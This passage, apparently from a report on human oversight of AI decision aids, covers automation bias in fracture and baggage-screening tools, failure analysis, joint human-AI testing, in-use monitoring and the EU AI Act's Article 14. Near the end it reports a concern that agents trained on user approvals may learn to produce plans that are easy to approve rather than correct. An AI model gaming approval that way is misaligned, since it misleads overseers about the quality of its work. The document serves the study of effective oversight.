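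If the AI flags the nodule, the reader has to agree that it matters, record it and arrange follow-up. If it doesn't, the reader also has to find the nodule by searching the lungs after the question about the ribs seems settled. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists train to find such incidental findings and are generally expected by their profession to report them. But the first reader in urgent care is often a nurse or an emergency doctor, and the radiology report may arrive days or weeks later.

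NICE warns that relying on fracture AI could reduce scrutiny of other conditions, and suggests that staff read the X-ray before they see the AI's result. Reading first might work better for findings other than fractures than it did for heart sounds, because a result of "no fracture" doesn't give readers a reason to doubt a nodule they have already seen.

The later radiology report is a second chance to catch the nodule, but the AI could affect that reading too. NICE's *Draft Guidance themed comments* says, in its replies to consultation comments, that the AI's results would be available to the radiology staff who write the report. Suppose that the first reader notices 40% of such nodules and the radiologist 90%, independently of each other. Together they would miss 6%. If a reassuring fracture result lowered those figures to 30% and 80%, they would miss 14%.

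Nobody knows whether the real effect is anywhere near that large. NICE left the detection of other conditions out of its assessment, and has asked for evidence on whether staff find them more or less often when using AI. Adding a nodule detector to every fracture tool would also cause some harm, because many incidental findings need no action, and reporting them can lead to worry and unnecessary care.

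## Finding these failures before and during use

Before buying a fracture tool, a hospital could foresee the missed lung nodule by working out what the reader would and wouldn't learn from the software. Engineers do this systematically in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), listing how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

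When a person and a machine share a task, the analysis also has to cover the hand-overs between them. Analyzing the gun detector alone would not have revealed what went wrong at Kenwood High School, because the reviewers' cancellation was not communicated successfully to the principal.

### Mapping who observes, decides and acts

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find such failures while engineers are still designing a system. The method divides decision-making into four stages: observe, orient (make sense of the observations), decide and act. The analyst draws these stages in parallel lanes for the person and the machine, and every arrow between the lanes is a hand-over. For each hand-over, the analyst adapts a general list of failures to the system and traces causes and effects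 through the diagram.

On the human side, the analyst asks whether people will use the output as the designer intended, or whether they will fall into the misuse, disuse or abuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. On the machine side, there are six properties to check:

- Accuracy is how often the output is acceptable.
- Bias is a persistent pattern in the unacceptable outputs.
- Variability is how much the output differs when the machine receives the same input again.
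- Stability is how little the output changes after a small change in the input.
- Uncertainty covers how the machine handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence.
- Robustness is how gracefully performance declines near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for.

Larwood and colleagues try this on an imaginary aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In one possible failure, a controller can't understand a recommendation in time, perhaps because the data are unusual or because the recommended order keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. The controller might then start to ignore the aid, or follow it without understanding it. Uber's software was similarly unstable in Tempe, where it kept changing its label for the pedestrian.

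The table applies the approach to a hypothetical baggage-screening aid. An X-ray machine scans each bag, and software draws a box around anything that looks like a weapon. A screener decides whether the bag needs a search, and if it does, another officer searches it.

| Class of failure | Hand-over | What could fail | Effect | How staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or signal | X-ray machine to software | A worn detector blurs the image | Knives score lower, so fewer of them get a box | The daily scan of a standard test object looks blurred |
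| Threshold or highlight | Software to screener | A manager raises the threshold to shorten queues | A small knife gets no box, and the screener passes the bag | The number of boxes per 1,000 bags drops |
| Operator | Screener to search officer | The officer takes the wrong bag off the belt | The owner leaves with the knife | The officer has to confirm finding the boxed object, and can't |
| Harder task or novel target | Bag to X-ray machine and software | Someone packs a plastic weapon unlike any in the training data | The weapon gets no box | Possibly nobody would |

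The last column is often the most useful. If its only entry is "the screener would spot it", the designers are relying on the same person they built the aid to help.

The map also has to show how people really work. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls a project on intensive care units, where nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving urgent medication without a prescription because no doctor was available. A new system could have let nurses record these doses and alert a doctor to approve them, but the nurses didn't want managers to know because they expected managers to stop the practice. Software built around the written rules might have blocked urgent treatment. Similarly, Kenwood's written procedure ended with the cancellation, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed the principal's message to the school resource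 officer.

FMEA can cover all four classes of failure before anyone gets hurt. But it can't measure how often a failure will happen, and it finds only failures that someone thinks of, so it is weakest on novel targets. Little evidence supports the versions designed for human-AI teams. Larwood and colleagues' example is fictional, and they don't test whether their categories reveal failures that other methods miss.

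### Testing people and AI together

Joint testing measures how people perform with the AI. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) defines the central question as whether a person and an AI together can do something that neither could do alone, or do it significantly better. To answer it, researchers compare people alone, the AI alone and both together on the same cases.

Test cases should include some where the AI is right, some where it is mediocre and some where it is wrong, as in the Ohio State experiment with nursing students. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes a family of methods for this kind of testing. One is Joint Activity Testing, which Michael Rayo and colleagues developed along with graphs of joint performance.

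Suppose screeners working alone find 80% of the weapons in a set of test bags. With the aid, they find 95% when it marks the weapon, 80% when its box covers only part of the weapon, and 50% when it marks something else. If these three types of output make up 80%, 15% and 5% of cases, the screeners find about 90% of weapons overall. If a later fault changes the mix to 40%, 20% and 40%, they find 74%, fewer than they find alone. An airport that knew only the 90% figure couldn't tell how far the aid could deteriorate before screeners would do better without it.

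People must also judge the same cases without the AI's help, because cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for them too. The experiment that gave radiologists wrong mammogram categories lacked this comparison.

The AI-only results matter because adding a person can worsen performance. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022–23. People with AI also outperformed both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with.

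*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the review in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, people with the AI 69% and people alone 55%. It concludes that people degraded the AI's performance. But the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, and where the law requires a person to decide, that gain matters more than the four-point loss.

A good joint score doesn't necessarily mean people are catching the AI's mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes the same comparison for AI research tasks, points out that the result depends on how the work is organised. A better joint score suggests the review helps when a person mostly reviews the AI's output, but it isn't evidence about oversight when the two mostly work in parallel.

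The cases should also vary in difficulty. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams with a supposed AI member overall, but not significantly on easy tasks. The study has limited direct relevance to decision aids because the "AI" was a human expert and the task involved controlling something rather than judging evidence. Still, a test that used only easy cases, such as neatly packed bags, could miss a similar problem.

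A simple trial can find a serious fault. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* reports a test with 22 intensive care nurses in a simulated ward. Their success rate was 90% across all tasks but only 45% for setting the severity limit, because the button was hard to see. Even if a hospital had chosen a sensible limit, many of its nurses might not have been able to set it.

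Joint tests are good at finding unsuitable thresholds, misleading highlights, deference to wrong advice and tasks too hard for the aid. They find a sensor fault or a novel target only if the testers include one. An afternoon's test can't reveal loss of skill over months, and a test that ended when the reviewers pressed "cancel" would have missed the failure at Kenwood. The evidence that joint tests find problems is fairly strong, since they exposed the harm from misplaced boxes on chocolate bars. Laboratory experiments can't show whether organisations that run joint tests have fewer accidents.

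### Monitoring during use

Some failures appear only after months of use. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest several ways to detect them, but they haven't tested these proposals.

One way to find these failures is to plant known errors in the AI's output and see whether the person catches them. A missed error could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. An organisation can also plant targets in the input, and what this tests depends on where the target is added. In baggage screening, for example, a digital knife inserted into a real bag's X-ray image tests the software and the screener, but it bypasses the X-ray detector, so it can't reveal that the detector is worn. A real bag containing a dummy knife tests the whole process, including the search, but takes more effort. Neither method tests for weapons that nobody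 has thought of.

A few seeded cases give little evidence of whether performance has changed. A screener who catches 90% of planted knives will catch 18 out of 20 on average, and catching 16 one month could easily be bad luck. With 200 tests, a fall from 180 to 160 would be very hard to explain by chance. Staff should also learn immediately that a case was a test, because seeded cases can undermine trust, as Bainbridge warned about artificial breakdowns. If the system alerts the police automatically, the test has to stop before anyone responds.

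Alert and override rates are easier to collect, since the software can log them. A sudden change in the alert rate may indicate a faulty sensor, an altered threshold or a different mix of cases, as with Epic's sepsis model early in the pandemic. Someone still has to find the cause, and a rare new type of weapon would hardly affect the rate.

The override rate, which is meant to show whether people are still exercising judgement, can stay the same while a system gets much worse. Suppose the baggage aid is wrong about 5% of bags and the screener catches 80% of its mistakes, so she overrides 4% of its outputs. Later, the aid is wrong about 10% of bags, but her attention has slipped and she catches only 40% of the mistakes. She still overrides 4% of outputs, but the share of bags with an uncorrected mistake has risen from 1% to 6%.

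Mitchell and colleagues therefore also suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that managers could use such data for surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve their scores. A screener with an override target can meet it by overriding correct outputs. *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, proposes tracking the percentage of AI recommendations that staff verify independently. That could be useful, but a nurse can record a check without thinking about it, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers into a log.

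Checks on input data are the most direct way to find silent sensor failures. Software can compare incoming data with those from the system's original tests and flag blurred images, missing results or patients much older than those in the test set. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, such a check could have detected that the sounds and pictures came from different recordings. But input checks don't reveal an inattentive operator or a badly chosen threshold, and they can't detect concept drift if the readings look normal and only their meaning has changed. They may also miss a novel target in an otherwise ordinary image. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning users when data approach the limits of a system's intended conditions, but admit that these limits can be hard to detect. The American reports of faulty input to medical devices show that such checks are needed, but don't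 show how well they would work.

Periods of unaided work give people practice and can reveal loss of skill, but they can't show whether the aid's threshold or highlights are wrong. An airport could turn off the boxes during randomly chosen shifts and plant similar test bags in every shift. Random selection would avoid the main weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study. But if the aid works well, screeners will miss more weapons during the unaided shifts. The mixed results from Poland and Norway also leave it unclear how much practice people need.

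### Knowledge, time and authority

Detecting a failure achieves little if the person who detects it can't act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective oversight. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that can be carried out in time.

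The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but they had poor information and about a minute to decide. The reviewers at Kenwood had the information and time they needed, but pressing "cancel" didn't give them control over everyone who had received the alert. Gaube and colleagues warn that people with responsibility but no power to prevent harm provide only an illusion of human control.

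They also argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might watch for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting such arrangements in four settings. In a hiring example, it revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can expose gaps in a documented arrangement, but this exercise didn't test whether using it improves oversight.

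A formal right to intervene can be almost useless if reviewers lack time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's weaknesses, but the latter requires knowing what those weaknesses are.

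Mitchell and colleagues object that current approaches do not account for how oversight affects people over time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are mainly concerned with AI agents that carry out many steps by themselves and ask a user to approve some of them. Users who keep approving an agent's work get less practice at gathering and weighing evidence, so they may lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

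Mitchell and colleagues question the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent takes actions, whereas a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, and that keeping track of a plan with many steps is much more demanding.

Their slogan is too strong for decision aids in general. Experienced endoscopists in Norway performed about as well after using AI as they had before. But an endoscopist with an AI aid still examines the patient herself, while someone supervising an agent may do none of the underlying work. Any decline could therefore be larger with agents. Some of the proposed remedies, such as enforced breaks and planted errors, would still work if the overseer's judgement had declined. Cognitive forcing, which they also recommend, didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

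### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 will make some of these conditions a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems in the European Union. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
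- remain aware of possible automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Being aware of automation bias may not protect people from it, as a warning didn't help the medical students in the prescribing experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital can undermine a well-designed system by giving staff too little time to question it. Organisations using high-risk systems also have some duties, including ensuring that overseers are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

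Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Even where the requirement applies, the second check may not be independent of the first, as with police face search.

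None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says Annex III uses include recruitment, education and law enforcement, and Annex I products include medical devices. It adds that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

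Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged older diagnostic tool that never had to meet Article 14.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist at Kenwood would have confirmed that reviewers could cancel an alert, but only a test that followed the alert all the way to the police would have shown that officers might come even after it was cancelled.
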